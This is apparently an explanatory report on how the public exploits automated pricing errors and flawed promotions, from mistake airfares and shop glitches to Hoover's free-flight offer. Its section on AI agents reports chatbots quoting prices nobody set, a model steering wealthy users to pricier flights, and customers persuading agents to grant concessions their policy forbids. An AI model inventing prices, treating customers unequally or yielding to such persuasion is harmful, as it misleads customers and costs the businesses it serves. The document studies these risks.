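# Exploitable offers: how the public takes advantage of automated pricing mistakes, and how to test AI agents that make deals

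## What makes an automated offer exploitable

An automated offer is a price, payout or promise that software makes to the public without a person approving each one. It is exploitable when strangers can profit at its maker's expense just by accepting it. Airlines, shops, betting firms and securities dealers have made automated offers for decades. More recently, companies have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that talk with people and can also act, for example by issuing refunds or setting prices. Automation lets a company deal cheaply with millions of customers, but it also means that one bad offer can reach thousands of them before anyone at the company notices.

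### Offers, takers and commitments

In American contract law, a person makes an offer by showing willingness to make a bargain in a way that would justify another person in thinking that their agreement will conclude it. This definition closely follows the wording of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of judge-made law, which Davis (2017) reproduces for students in *Contracts in United States Common Law*. Acceptance is the other person's agreement to the terms, given in the way the maker invited, such as clicking a "buy" button. The law looks at how a reasonable person would read the maker's conduct, so a company can make an offer that nobody who works there had in mind.

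Under the Restatement, an offer can end through refusal, a counter-offer, the passing of time, withdrawal by the maker, or the death or incapacity of either side. Software mostly makes standing offers, which remain open for anyone to accept until the maker changes or withdraws them. The person or program that accepts is the taker.

Lawyers in many countries treat a price on a web page as an invitation rather than an offer. The customer's order is the offer, and the shop's confirmation is the acceptance. Shops often write their terms to match. This distinction can decide a court case, but it does less to prevent losses, because a checkout that confirms orders automatically accepts almost any order the page allows.

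Automated offers hurt their makers by committing them to prices, payouts or promises that they must honour or can withdraw only at a cost. A shop that corrects a wrong price before anyone orders has committed to nothing. Once customers have paid and the parcels have shipped, going back on the price means refunds, angry calls and possibly a lawsuit.

### Why an open offer is a free option

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, with no obligation to do so. A right to buy is a call, and a right to sell is a put. People pay for options because the holder can use one when it is profitable and let it expire otherwise.

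Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, pointed out that dealers give such rights away all day. A share dealer posts a bid, the price at which the dealer will buy, and a slightly higher ask, the price at which the dealer will sell. As Wei (1994) explains in *Anticipations of Foreign Exchange Volatility and Bid-Ask Spreads*, the bid is a put, or right to sell, held by anyone who might want to sell, and the ask is a call, or right to buy, held by anyone who might want to buy. Options always have some value, and the dealer charges nothing for these, so posting quotes loses money by itself. The dealer has to earn it back from customers who pay the gap between bid and ask but know nothing the dealer doesn't, such as those who trade because they need cash.

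A customer who accepts a dealer's quote may be doing so because they know something the dealer doesn't, and the dealer has to charge everyone for that possibility. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) traces this concern to a 1971 article by Bagehot. Its model removes every other reason for a gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices by setting the dealer's running costs and profits to zero, and the gap remains.

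The same reasoning applies to things other than shares. Let *V* be what a thing is worth to somebody and *p* the posted price. A person who accepts the offer gains *V* − *p*, and a person who declines gains nothing. People can choose whichever is better, so they gain the larger of *V* − *p* and zero, and never lose, however badly the maker has set *p*. The maker has no such choice. Suppose that a pricing program errs upwards as often as downwards, and by as much, so that its prices are right on average. It will still lose money on its errors, because shoppers buy the underpriced goods and leave the overpriced ones. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the people who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous.

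Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, describes a standing sell order on an exchange as a call option granted to the whole market. Only the first traders to reach the order can use the option, which ends when they fill the order or its owner cancels it. The order covers a fixed number of shares, but a price on a website usually has no quantity limit. The same price remains available after each purchase, so a shop with deep stock has in effect granted a separate option to every visitor.

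Shops have some protection that dealers lack. Most of their customers aren't looking for pricing mistakes, and an ordinary profit margin absorbs small errors. But anyone can see that £10 is too low a price for a sofa, whereas exploiting a dealer's mistake takes fresh information or fast computers.

A maker who cannot stop giving options away can make them short-lived or choose who gets them. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) measures these two defences on one scale, using automated pools that exchange one cryptocurrency for another. Such a pool must fill every valid order, so it cannot turn away well-informed traders and can only try to refresh its prices sooner. In market data from June to August 2026, repricing every second instead of every twelve seconds cut the expected price move that a stale quote faced by 84.5%. An ordinary web checkout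 also sells to whoever arrives, so unless somebody has built in a check, the maker's main protection is to notice a mistake quickly.

### How one bad price becomes a mass loss

A single overgenerous sale rarely does much harm. A mass loss requires an error or a bad design, automatic repetition, and a commitment that is hard to undo.

Errors produce mistaken offers, whose terms their makers did not intend, such as a price with a misplaced decimal point. Bad design can make an offer exploitable even when its terms are deliberate. For example, a company might promise a gift worth more than the purchase needed to claim it because it misjudged how many people would read the terms and compare the two values.

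Computers can repeat a pricing mistake many times before anyone notices it. Groebner (2004) writes in *Oops! the Legal Consequences of and Solutions to Online Pricing Errors* that physical shops can catch a pricing error quickly, while online retailers may receive thousands of orders before they detect one. A cashier who rings up a wardrobe for the price of a lamp will probably stop and ask, but checkout software will do it again for the next customer. The New Zealand newspaper Bay of Plenty Times reported that the website of Harvey Norman, a furniture and electronics chain, spent eight hours selling hundreds of furniture products at wrong prices, some below $100.

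Whether such an episode ends in a loss depends on what the company that made the offer can take back. Harvey Norman pointed to small print that let it reject any offer to purchase. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, United Airlines cancelled thousands of bookings after word of a pricing loophole spread around the world. But a right to cancel doesn't help once the customer has eaten the meal, or withdrawn and spent the payout.

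An OpenAI billing error in November 2026 had all three ingredients. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), the company mistakenly discounted usage of its new GPT-6.2 models for most users during launch week. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other. OpenAI's systems had applied the wrong rate automatically, and the company had already delivered the computing. It chose not to charge anyone for the difference, and gave subscribers a one-time reset of their usage limits as an apology. Most of the people who benefited were probably just using the product rather than looking for a bargain, so a company that blames such a loss on opportunists may be wrong.

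### What a mistake costs

A rough estimate of the damage needs only a handful of quantities:

> loss = takers per hour × hours open × units each × (cost − price) × share not undone + cost of undoing the rest

"Hours open" is the window, the time from when a bad offer appears to when it is withdrawn. "Share not undone" is the fraction of sales that the maker honours, willingly or not.

Suppose a shop pays £80 for a coffee machine and means to sell it for £100, but a misplaced decimal point lists it online at £10. The shop loses £70 on every sale. If 500 buyers an hour take two machines each and the error lasts four hours, the shop sells 4,000 machines and loses £280,000, if it honours every order. If it had limited each customer to one machine and caught the error after 30 minutes, it would have sold 250 machines at the same wrong price and lost £17,500, one sixteenth as much.

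Cancelling orders also reduces the loss, though it costs money. Suppose the shop had left the four-hour window and the two-machine baskets unchanged but cancelled nine in ten of the 2,000 orders, spending £5 per cancellation on refund fees and staff time. The 200 remaining orders would cost £28,000 and the cancellations £9,000, for a total of £37,000.

The formula uses cost because that is the money the shop spends. The missing £20 of profit is a further loss only if the buyer would have paid £100, or if bargain hunters bought all the stock before a full-price customer came. The number of takers per hour is seldom steady, because people tell each other about bargains. If it doubles every hour, 8 of every 15 takers in a four-hour offer come in the last hour, so closing the offer an hour sooner would save more than half the loss.

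Before anything has gone wrong, the more useful figure is the exposure, which is the most the maker can lose before the offer is stopped. Estimating it requires pessimistic guesses about how many takers will come and how long the error will last, unless something caps the total. If the warehouse holds 1,000 coffee machines and the website cannot sell more than are in stock, the exposure to a £10 price is £70,000, however many people try to buy one.

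### Taking an offer, and cheating

Accepting a mistaken offer usually isn't theft, though people who do it are often accused of stealing. A buyer who pays the displayed price through the ordinary checkout hasn't entered a system without permission or lied. That isn't true of a buyer who alters the price in the data sent to the shop's server, logs in with an employee's password, or invents fifty identities to claim fifty welcome bonuses. Oxford University Press' *When websites display the wrong price* explains that under English contract law, parties have no general duty to act ethically and may take advantage of each other's mistakes unless a legal rule forbids it.

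One such rule covers mistakes about the terms of a contract, including the price, so a shop may be able to get out of selling a sofa to a buyer who knew of the error. Whether the buyer has committed a crime is a separate question, and a buyer can easily lose the sofa without committing one.

Some cases are harder to classify. John Kane found a bug in video poker machines that let him collect the same win twice, as Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013) describes. Kane would win a hand at low stakes, leave that game, raise the stakes to the machine's maximum and go back. The old win was still on the screen, and pressing the cash-out button paid it again at the new stakes, so a win of $820 yielded a further $8,200. Kane and a partner, Andre Nestor, pressed only the buttons that the casino had provided. Prosecutors charged them in January 2011 with computer fraud and conspiracy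 to commit wire fraud, according to Ifrah Law's *Taking Advantage of a Video Poker Glitch Can Land you in Jail* (2013). The government did not allege any physical tampering, as Orrick's *Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2013) notes, and a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking charges, finding that the machine was not a "protected computer" under the statute. Prosecutors moved to drop the indictment in November 2013, and the case never reached a jury.

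Avraham Eisenberg's case involved far more money. He drove up the price of a cryptocurrency token called MNGO, then borrowed against the inflated value on Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform that runs on automatic contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) puts the sum at $110 million. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but in May 2025 a federal judge threw out two of the convictions and acquitted him on the third charge, finding inadequate proof that he had made false representations to the platform.

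The ruling does not make everything that software permits legal. Part of it rested on the fact that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains. Mango Markets also had unusually few rules. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, it had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and no requirement to repay loans. A shop with written conditions might well fare better in court. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) stresses that what the code allowed had no bearing on how the court judged Eisenberg's conduct on other trading platforms, where it looked at the effect on the wider market.

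### When the maker is an AI agent

A price list is the same for everyone, which makes it easy to copy but also easy to check, whereas an AI agent can make a different offer in every conversation. In June 2026 a man in Toronto tried to sell his used car back to a BMW dealer by text message, and "Quinn", apparently a member of staff, offered him $27,162.79. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), which draws on CBC News reporting, an employee then phoned to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot, that the car was worth about $20,000 and that the offer was invalid. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC got in touch. The agent had mistaken the customer's car loan balance for the price the dealer should pay.

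Quinn made a plain error without anyone persuading it, and with one taker the error cost a little over $7,000. If Quinn misread the figure the same way in every such conversation, each seller would hear a different wrong offer, and no single number would look odd to the staff. Sellers who owed less than their cars were worth would get poor offers and go elsewhere, while those who owed more would accept at once. The dealer would end up buying the cars it overvalued, by the logic that Copeland and Galai described.

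Language models seem prone to treating customers differently. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that in experiments by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights costing $198 more on average to wealthy customer profiles than to low-income ones. Those agents were shopping for the customer, so the result is weak evidence of how generous a seller's agent would be, but it suggests that testing an agent with one imaginary customer is not enough. Language models can also produce prices that nobody set. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) observes that a chatbot asked what something costs will nearly always name a figure. If the chatbot belongs to the seller, an invented price may become a commitment, because courts and regulators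 have begun to hold businesses to what their chatbots say, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

An agent normally works under a policy, the written rules about what it may offer, refund or change, and an adversarial customer can try to persuade it to make a concession that the policy forbids. A human clerk who is fooled once may become warier and warn colleagues, but an agent usually begins each conversation from the same model and instructions, with no memory of the last one. A message that worked once therefore has a fair chance of working again, and anyone can paste it into a forum. Models vary their replies, so the copied message will sometimes fail, but trying again takes only a minute. In the loss formula, takers per hour becomes attempts per hour multiplied by the share that succeed.

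Telling an AI agent that a parcel never arrived when it did looks much like ordinary fraud, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the lie was told to software. A customer who argues, pleads or keeps asking has said nothing false, and is closer to the shopper at the checkout.

A company can correct an agent once and the fix applies to every later conversation, whereas it would have to correct a thousand gullible clerks one by one. But it first has to discover the problem. A pricing error tends to show up as a burst of identical orders at an absurd price. Concessions that customers win by talking may differ in size and each have a plausible reason on file, so customers could keep exploiting the agent for weeks before the company notices.

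## Airline fares and shop prices published by mistake

Airlines have more experience with mistaken offers than almost anyone. They publish hundreds of millions of fares, change millions of them every day, and sell tickets months before the flight, which leaves plenty of time to dispute whether a wrong fare should stand. Shops make similar errors, but the disputes tend to be shorter because the shop soon has to decide whether to ship the goods.

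### From the airline's filing to the ticket

To create a traditional fare, an airline's pricing staff divide the seats on a flight into booking classes, so that they can sell similar seats at different prices, and set a fare for each class with conditions such as refund rules. They then send, or "file", the fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), a clearinghouse that a group of large airlines owns. Pavlenko describes the next steps in *ATPCO Explained*. ATPCO checks that each fare is correctly structured and passes it to global distribution systems such as Amadeus and Sabre, the reservation platforms that travel agencies use. These systems combine the fare with flight schedules and the airline's live count of free seats, and send the result to travel websites, where customers book. Airlines use the same fare data in their own reservation systems. Low-cost carriers such as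 Ryanair mostly bypass ATPCO and the distribution systems and sell directly to customers.

Some pricing mistakes happen when somebody types the fare. In Cranky Flier's *How Mistake Fares Get Filed and Why Korean Messed Up*, a blogger who used to set fares at America West admits to filing two wrong ones and calls such errors a rite of passage for pricing staff. One was a $62 round trip between Indianapolis and Santa Barbara. He had left a digit off the front or the back, so the intended price was something like $462 or $620. A travel agent in Indiana found the fare and told his friends. America West sold a few dozen tickets before anyone there noticed, and it honoured them.

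ATPCO's checks should be better at catching a badly formed fare than a mistaken price, because a $62 ticket is technically valid and budget airlines advertise genuine fares that are lower. Still, *Airlines Can Remove Fare Errors Faster With ATPCO’s New Feature*, an article from the airline trade association APEX, says ATPCO's tools stop 99% of erroneous fares before publication. Stricter checks can also block genuine fares. A Cranky Flier reader who claimed to have run pricing at Mesa Air Group recalled a real $9 fare that most distribution systems held back as suspicious. The reader said those systems had the wrong contact details for the airline, so for three days it sold the fare only through Sabre without knowing.

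Some fares are mistakes even though the number is right. One Mile at a Time's *Airline Mistake Fares* lists fares that staff file in the wrong booking class, so that a first-class seat gets an economy price, as well as fares in the wrong currency and fares without their fuel surcharge. Going, a company that alerts subscribers to cheap flights, blamed new partnerships between airlines for about half of the mistake fares it spotted in 2025, according to Moneywise's *2025 was a record-breaking year for mistake airfares*. One airline would price a round trip like a one-way, while its partner kept its regular fares.

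A correctly filed fare can also go wrong later. According to Skift's *What Happens When a Mistake Fare Goes Sideways?*, errors can arise at online travel agencies, in distribution systems and at a few other points in the booking process. Currency conversion seems to be a common cause. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that ultra-low fares usually come from prices typed in by hand or converted into foreign currencies. A wrong exchange rate can underprice every fare that goes through the faulty converter, rather than the single fare affected by a missing digit, and the airline's pricing staff will see nothing wrong in what they filed.

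Pricing errors are very rare relative to the number of fares airlines publish. ATPCO (2025) counts 419 million fares in its database and 18 million changes a day. An error rate of one in a million changes would produce 18 wrong fares a day, but the Los Angeles Times put the actual number of mistake fares at only a few a month. That number leaves out most of the fares that are too high, because nobody rushes to buy those. Cranky Flier's author once filed a $9,000 domestic fare by mistake and didn't worry about it, since the booking system would offer the next fare up, often a few dollars more than the one he had meant to file. APEX is more concerned, and notes that it is hard to measure how many customers an inflated fare puts off.

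For years, airlines had trouble withdrawing fares they had published by mistake. ATPCO sent out corrections on a fixed schedule, four times a day for flights within the United States and Canada and once a day for international ones. An airline that couldn't wait had to telephone the staff of each distribution system and ask them to remove the fare by hand. In 2018 and 2019, ATPCO introduced a tool that withdraws a domestic fare within 15 minutes and an international one within an hour.

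The faster tool helps only once the airline knows about the mistake. Korean Air once sold round trips from the United States to the Pacific island nation of Palau for between $485 and $560, and took three or four days to notice. An ATPCO manager told the Los Angeles Times that airlines could still lose tens of millions of dollars in 15 minutes. That is possible, but the airline would have to sell at least 2,000 tickets in that time, each underpriced by $10,000. The estimate also includes a lot of money that bargain hunters would never have paid.

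Airlines are moving from fares filed in advance to prices that software calculates at the moment of search. In 2022, ATPCO set a goal for airlines to create 80% of offers this way by 2026. Going's spokesperson listed AI and dynamic pricing tools among the likely causes of the 2025 errors, though this was an outsider's guess. If prices come to depend on who is searching, a mistaken price may be harder to pass on to strangers and harder for the airline to spot.

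### United's free tickets and Cathay Pacific's New Year fares

On 12 September 2013, United Airlines sold domestic flights at a fare of $0. Customers paid only the security fee, so a round trip cost $5 to $10, even between Honolulu and Washington. A United manager explained on frequent-flyer forums that an error in one of the day's filings had made certain fares display as zero. *Massive Fare Mistake Leads to $0 Domestic Tickets on United Airlines* (Klint, 2013) reports that some people booked more than two dozen tickets. Klint was taking a shower in an airport lounge when the news reached FlyerTalk, the best known of these forums, and United had switched off all bookings by the time he understood what was happening, so the fares were probably available only briefly. United honoured the tickets but did not say how many there were.

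Switching off bookings stopped sales at the mistaken fare, but it also turned away everyone who wanted to pay a normal fare. Companies that can't quickly withdraw a single price can end up stopping all sales.

Cathay Pacific mispriced tickets during a seat sale at the end of 2018. Fortune's *Cathay Pacific Honors $16,000 First-Class Fares Sold for $675* (2019) describes business-class round trips from Da Nang, Vietnam, to New York from $675. APEX attributes the price to a human data-entry error. A travel blogger wrote about the fare on 31 December, and on 2 January the airline promised on social media to honour it. Cathay said it did "not want to go back on our promise to our customers". Two weeks later it mistakenly sold a handful of similar tickets for $1,512 and honoured those too.

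The $16,000 in the headline was the price of the same journey in other months, after the sale had ended. During the sale, Cathay offered business-class round trips from Vietnam to Los Angeles from $2,940. New York is farther, but Cathay probably meant to charge much closer to $3,000 than to $16,000, so it lost less than the headlines implied. Press accounts of pricing errors nearly always compare the mistaken price with the highest one available.

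### Three currency errors

In September 2012, a currency-conversion error put business- and first-class tickets from Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, on sale for a small fraction of their usual price. Swiss International Air Lines cancelled tickets, and some buyers complained to Canada's transport regulator.

In February 2015, United sold business-class tickets from Europe to the United States for as little as $51. Skift attributed the error to an outside company that converted Danish kroner into dollars. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*, buyers got the low price only if they used United's Danish website, which showed prices in kroner throughout the purchase, and gave Denmark as the country of their billing address. Thousands of people bought tickets, which United then cancelled. The department took no action against the airline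 because United had not marketed the fares to Americans, but it expressed concern that some buyers had lied about where they lived.

Unlike the buyers of the $0 fares, these customers had told a small lie by picking the wrong country from a menu. An airline can rarely prove that a customer knew a price was wrong, but it can easily search its own records for American credit cards with a Danish billing country.

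The third error occurred in April 2023, when the Vietnamese website of the Japanese airline All Nippon Airways (ANA) applied the wrong currency conversion rate. Lee and Singh (2023) spoke to some of the buyers for *Airline accidentally sells $10,000 trans-continental business class tickets for $300*. Johnny Wong booked a business-class return from Jakarta to Honolulu for 13 million Vietnamese dong, or $550. The same fare later cost $8,200. Herman Yip, who runs a travel website, got a first-class round trip from Jakarta to the Caribbean, a journey for which one buyer paid $890, nearly a twentieth of the usual fare.

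ANA first said it would honour the tickets, then said it hadn't decided and promised an answer by the end of the month. In the meantime, passengers could still fly on the cheap tickets. The following week, ANA cancelled and refunded every booking. Air Freight News' *Travelers lose ultra-cheap first class tickets after ANA cancellation* reports that ANA traced the error to a fare-quote system from Amadeus, and that Amadeus confirmed a technical fault had shown wrong prices for specific cabins. Neither company disclosed how many people had bought tickets.

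### Shops

Shops often leave pricing to outside software too. Many small businesses that sell through Amazon use repricing programs, which watch competitors' prices and adjust the seller's own to match or undercut them. In December 2014 one such program, RepricerExpress, set many sellers' goods on Amazon's British site to one penny for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some goods had already left its warehouses, and the small sellers bore the loss. ANA could undo its supplier's error because nearly all of the flights were still to come, but these sellers could not undo sales of goods that had already shipped.

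In August 2026, Liquorland, the drinks business of the Australian supermarket chain Coles, mistakenly listed 24-packs of Jack Daniel's and cola for $27 instead of about $130. Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026) traces the rush to a Reddit post by the team behind CW Scanner, a website that tracks prices. The post had about 184,000 views by midday. Other users found similar discounts on beer and more premixed drinks, and posted screenshots of their orders. Thousands of shoppers arrived, and the Coles website and app went down for several hours that Saturday, which also affected people trying to order groceries.

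IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026) describes reports in July 2026 that some online orders at the Texan supermarket chain H-E-B were going through without payment, although the prices appear to have been correct. As the news spread on social media, customers boasted of free groceries worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. H-E-B suspended online ordering, and videos showed staff putting cancelled orders back on the shelves.

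Those figures are customers' own claims, and people who post about free groceries have some reason to exaggerate. In *H-E-B resumes curbside, home delivery orders after self-imposed pause, spokesperson says*, Rocha and Ibarra (2026) report that H-E-B called the suspension a self-imposed pause and said that neither a software crash nor a security breach was behind it. H-E-B did not give the actual cause. It is unknown how many orders left the shops unpaid or how long the fault lasted. H-E-B seems to have been able to cancel some orders at little cost because it still had the food. A grocer that lets customers collect their orders has some hours between taking an order and handing over the goods, and a check during that time is far more useful than one the next day.

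### How the public finds an error

Finding mistaken prices has become a business. Skift describes a community called The Flight Deal that used an algorithm to flag odd prices among millions of fares, while staff at another site, Airfarewatchdog, searched thousands by hand each day. Scott Keyes started the company now called Going after he came across a $130 return flight from New York to Milan in 2013 and friends asked him to tell them about the next one. By 2019 he employed 40 people to look for mistakes and unadvertised bargains.

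From there the news spreads to forums, blogs and social media. The Department of Transportation noted in 2015 that an airline may sell thousands of tickets before it can withdraw a fare, even if it acts promptly. Every extra channel shortens the time between the first discovery and the rush to buy. News of the America West fare spread by word of mouth, and people bought a few dozen tickets. They would probably have bought many more if the fare had been posted on Reddit.

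Companies can also read the forums, and Skift reports that airline revenue managers monitor them for errors. Posting a fare can therefore hurt people who have already bought a ticket. They want few others to buy, because a larger total loss makes the airline more likely to cancel, and they want the airline not to notice the error. Forum users therefore usually advise each other not to phone the company. Asking whether a fare is real gains the caller nothing if it is, and may alert someone who can withdraw it. The call may also leave a record that the customer suspected an error.

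Yet people keep sharing these mistakes. A poster earns thanks from strangers, and an alert service gains subscribers by being first. The Reddit post about Coles was unlikely to stay secret among 184,000 readers, even though it warned them that the shop might notice: "Go get it before it runs out (or they notice) I guess."

Additional buyers can even help the earlier ones. After Korean Air cancelled the Palau tickets, passengers organised a media campaign, helped by a consumer group that gave them instructions and named journalists. Elliott, in *Korean Air cancels tickets because of fare error*, puts the number of voided transactions at several hundred, and a dozen customers would have struggled to attract as much attention.

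The deal sites also supply most of the statistics on how common errors are, and their figures are hard to reconcile. Moneywise reports that Going counted 15 mistake fares in 2025, more than double the 2024 number and the most since it began keeping records. But in May 2019, when the company was still called Scott's Cheap Flights, Keyes told the Los Angeles Times that he had identified 31 that year. Perhaps Going has since adopted a stricter definition, or started its records later. Either way, the 2025 record is poor evidence that airlines are making more mistakes than they used to, and Going concedes that some of the 15 may have been deliberate sales.

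### Who takes a mistaken price

Evidence about who takes these offers is mostly anecdotal, and the people who talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical. Lee and Singh name two buyers of ANA tickets. One ran a travel website and the other worked in the airline industry, so both were well placed to know what a normal fare was. Keyes says that the people who succeed book quickly and are flexible about when they travel, which would favour enthusiasts over families tied to school holidays.

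Some people who buy mistaken fares don't want the trip. Cranky Flier suggested that many of Korean Air's customers were making a "mileage run", a flight taken to collect frequent-flyer points. Others look for mistaken fares for fun, and Skift compares this to hunting for Easter eggs. Klint resented United's recent increase in its fees for changing a ticket, and described the $0 fares as divine retribution for it. The H-E-B episode set off a discussion of high grocery prices, so some shoppers may have felt that the company owed them something, though nobody seems to have surveyed them.

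A simpler reason is that trying costs very little, since the customer gets a refund if the company cancels. Moneywise advises readers to book at once, directly with the airline, and to put off paying for hotels until the airline has issued the ticket. A buyer who does this has something close to the free option that Copeland and Galai described, so even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

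Some buyers don't realise that a price is a mistake, and the Palau fares show how hard it can be to tell. Cranky Flier called the $500 fare an obvious mistake. Elliott, who strongly disapproves of people who exploit errors, thought it very good but "not too good to be true". A regular visitor to Palau commented that he had once paid about $500 from Hawaii and would have believed a price under $1,000 from San Francisco, at least from an airline that normally competed on the route. Elliott had heard that several of the cancelled bookings were for honeymoons, and those couples can't be expected to recognise a mistake that experienced travellers disagree about.

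### Honour or cancel

Live and Let's Fly, the blog that Klint writes for, quotes an old newspaper report in which United, Continental, Southwest, JetBlue and Singapore Airlines said that they did not cancel mistaken tickets, however large the error. United's spokeswoman called this "the right thing to do", but United later cancelled mistaken tickets in 2012 and 2015.

| Mistaken fare | Price (usual price, where known) | Outcome | Source |
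|---|---|---|---|
| United, California to New Zealand, business class, 2007 | $1,062 ($10,620) | Honoured | Live and Let's Fly |
| Korean Air, United States to Palau | $485–560 | Cancelled after two months | Cranky Flier |
| United, United States to Hong Kong, 2012 | About $35 | Cancelled | Los Angeles Times |
| Delta, Raleigh to Philadelphia, 2013 | $35 (about $350) | Honoured if paid for before Delta found the error | Los Angeles Times |
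| United, domestic flights, 2013 | $5–10 | Honoured | Skift |
| Singapore Airlines, business class, 2014 | Economy fares | Honoured | Fortune |
| United, Europe to United States, business class, 2015 | From $51 | Cancelled | Department of Transportation |
| Hong Kong Airlines, California to Asia, business class, 2018 | $561 | Honoured | Fortune |
| Cathay Pacific, Da Nang to New York, business class, 2018–19 | $675 (about $16,000) | Honoured | Fortune |
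| ANA, Jakarta to Honolulu, business class, 2023 | $550 ($8,200) | Cancelled about a week later | Air Freight News |

The size of the discount doesn't predict whether an airline will honour a mistaken fare. United honoured tickets that cost nothing, while Korean Air cancelled tickets at prices some travellers found believable. These are only the cases that reached the press, so they may be a poor guide to how often airlines honour their mistakes. US regulators generally made airlines honour mistaken fares between 2012 and 2015, so United may have had little choice in 2013. Cathay's decision to honour its fares in 2019 looks more voluntary.

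The case for honouring mistaken fares rests partly on how little an extra passenger can cost the airline. Skift calculates that selling 10,000 tickets at $5 instead of $500 loses $5 million, but that is right only if every seat would otherwise have sold for $500. If only one in five would have, the airline loses $1 million in full-price sales. If each of the other 8,000 passengers costs it $40 in fuel, food and handling, that adds $320,000, while the tickets bring in $50,000. The total loss is then $1.27 million, about a quarter of Skift's figure. It would be lower still if the flights were mostly empty, and much higher if they were full.

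Airlines also have a cap on their losses. One of Cranky Flier's readers pointed out that an airline releases only a limited number of seats on each flight in each booking class, so a mistake in a cheap class can affect only those seats. A shop has neither advantage, because it has paid for every bottle of bourbon it gives away, and one customer can take a lot of them.

A company that honours a mistaken price gets publicity in return for its loss. When Cathay honoured its fares, it was recovering from a data breach that had exposed the details of 9.4 million passengers. Newspapers around the world reported that it had kept its word, and this most likely cost Cathay less than an advertising campaign. But honouring mistakes works best when it is rare, because an airline that always did so would teach people to buy more tickets next time.

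People who defend cancellation also appeal to fairness. Elliott argues that anyone who knowingly books a mistaken fare is stealing from the airline, and in a 2014 proposal the Department of Transportation asked for comments on how to deal with "bad faith" purchases. Skift thinks cancellation is reasonable when an outside supplier caused the error, as with the Danish fares. A passenger might give this less weight than Skift does, because the airline chose the supplier and can seek compensation from it, and the customer never knew the supplier existed.

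Customers also appeal to fairness. A reader of the blog Cranky Flier complained that a traveller who types the wrong date usually has 24 hours to correct it and after that pays a $150 fee plus any difference in fare, while airlines expect to correct their own mistakes weeks later at no charge. Another reader proposed giving airlines the same 24 hours.

Airlines need to act quickly on mistaken fares because customers make plans around their tickets. Korean Air withdrew the Palau fares on 6 September but did not tell customers until 7 November that it would not honour them. It offered a refund or a ticket at its lowest fare of the past year, reimbursed hotel and other cancellation costs, and added a $200 voucher. Cranky Flier considered this generous and would have accepted it the day after the error. By November, however, people had arranged their holidays around the trip, and one passenger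 was due to leave in nine days. The airline had spent the two months debating internally and asking regulators what it was allowed to do, but it could have told customers on the first day that their tickets were in doubt. ANA acted much sooner, but it first promised to honour the fares, which encouraged people to make plans that it then upset.

Elliott was too pessimistic in concluding that Korean Air had to honour all of the tickets or none, because it couldn't know why each person had booked. Delta set its cutoff at the moment it discovered its error, which it could establish from its own records. A commenter on Klint's post suggested that United honour the free tickets but award no frequent-flyer miles for them. That would hardly bother someone who wanted to visit their sister in Houston, but it would give people who had booked two dozen flights to collect points little reason to board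 any of them.

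## Promotions that cost more than their sponsors planned

Nearly all the wrong fares and shop prices were slips, but a promotion can also ruin a sponsor that published exactly the terms it intended. In a design failure like this, the terms are worth more to customers than the sponsor can earn from them. In a payout failure, the terms are sound, but the sponsor announces the wrong winner or sends the wrong amount. Proofreading won't catch a design failure, because the terms contain no typo. Payout failures, such as staff paying prizes in the wrong currency, can happen even after careful analysis of the terms.

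### Hoover's free flights

In the summer of 1992 the British arm of Hoover, the vacuum cleaner maker, had more appliances than it could sell. It offered two free return flights to Europe to anyone who spent £100 on its products, and that autumn it added flights to the United States. Two tickets to New York were worth about £600, and the cheapest qualifying cleaner cost £119.

Hoover's managers expected few buyers to claim the flights. A customer had to post the receipt, wait for a form, return it by a deadline and propose several dates and airports, which Hoover could refuse. Hoover also expected travel agents to sell hotels, insurance and car hire to the people who did claim, with the commissions helping to pay for the flights. Many promotions rely on buyers forgetting to claim. A company that offers a £5 rebate by post can be fairly sure that many buyers will never send in the form.

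As an invented example, suppose Hoover earned £30 on each cleaner and paid £300 for each pair of flights after commissions. It would break even if one buyer in ten claimed. If half of them claimed, it would lose an average of £120 per cleaner, and selling more cleaners would increase the loss. A company with the same margin that gave away a £10 iron would make money even if every buyer claimed, so misjudging take-up would not put it at a loss.

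Hoover's assumption failed because take-up depends on the value of the prize. People who would forget to claim a £5 rebate will fill in a lot of forms for a trip to Florida. The offer also attracted people who had no use for a vacuum cleaner and bought one only to get cheap flights. They had every reason to claim, so this is adverse selection again. Unused Hoovers soon appeared in the classified ads.

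About 220,000 people eventually flew, at a cost of almost £50 million, or roughly £450 for each pair of travellers. That was nearly four times the price of the cheapest qualifying cleaner. Many other buyers never got their flights, and some were still suing years later. Hoover's American parent, Maytag, dismissed senior managers and sold the European business in 1995.

A better test would have been to calculate what the offer was worth to the customer who used it most profitably, whatever the forecast take-up. That customer buys the cheapest cleaner, claims the flights and sells the cleaner unused. If it sells for £60, the customer has paid £59 for two transatlantic tickets, a price that would clearly attract many people.

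### The lottery ticket that was worth more than its price

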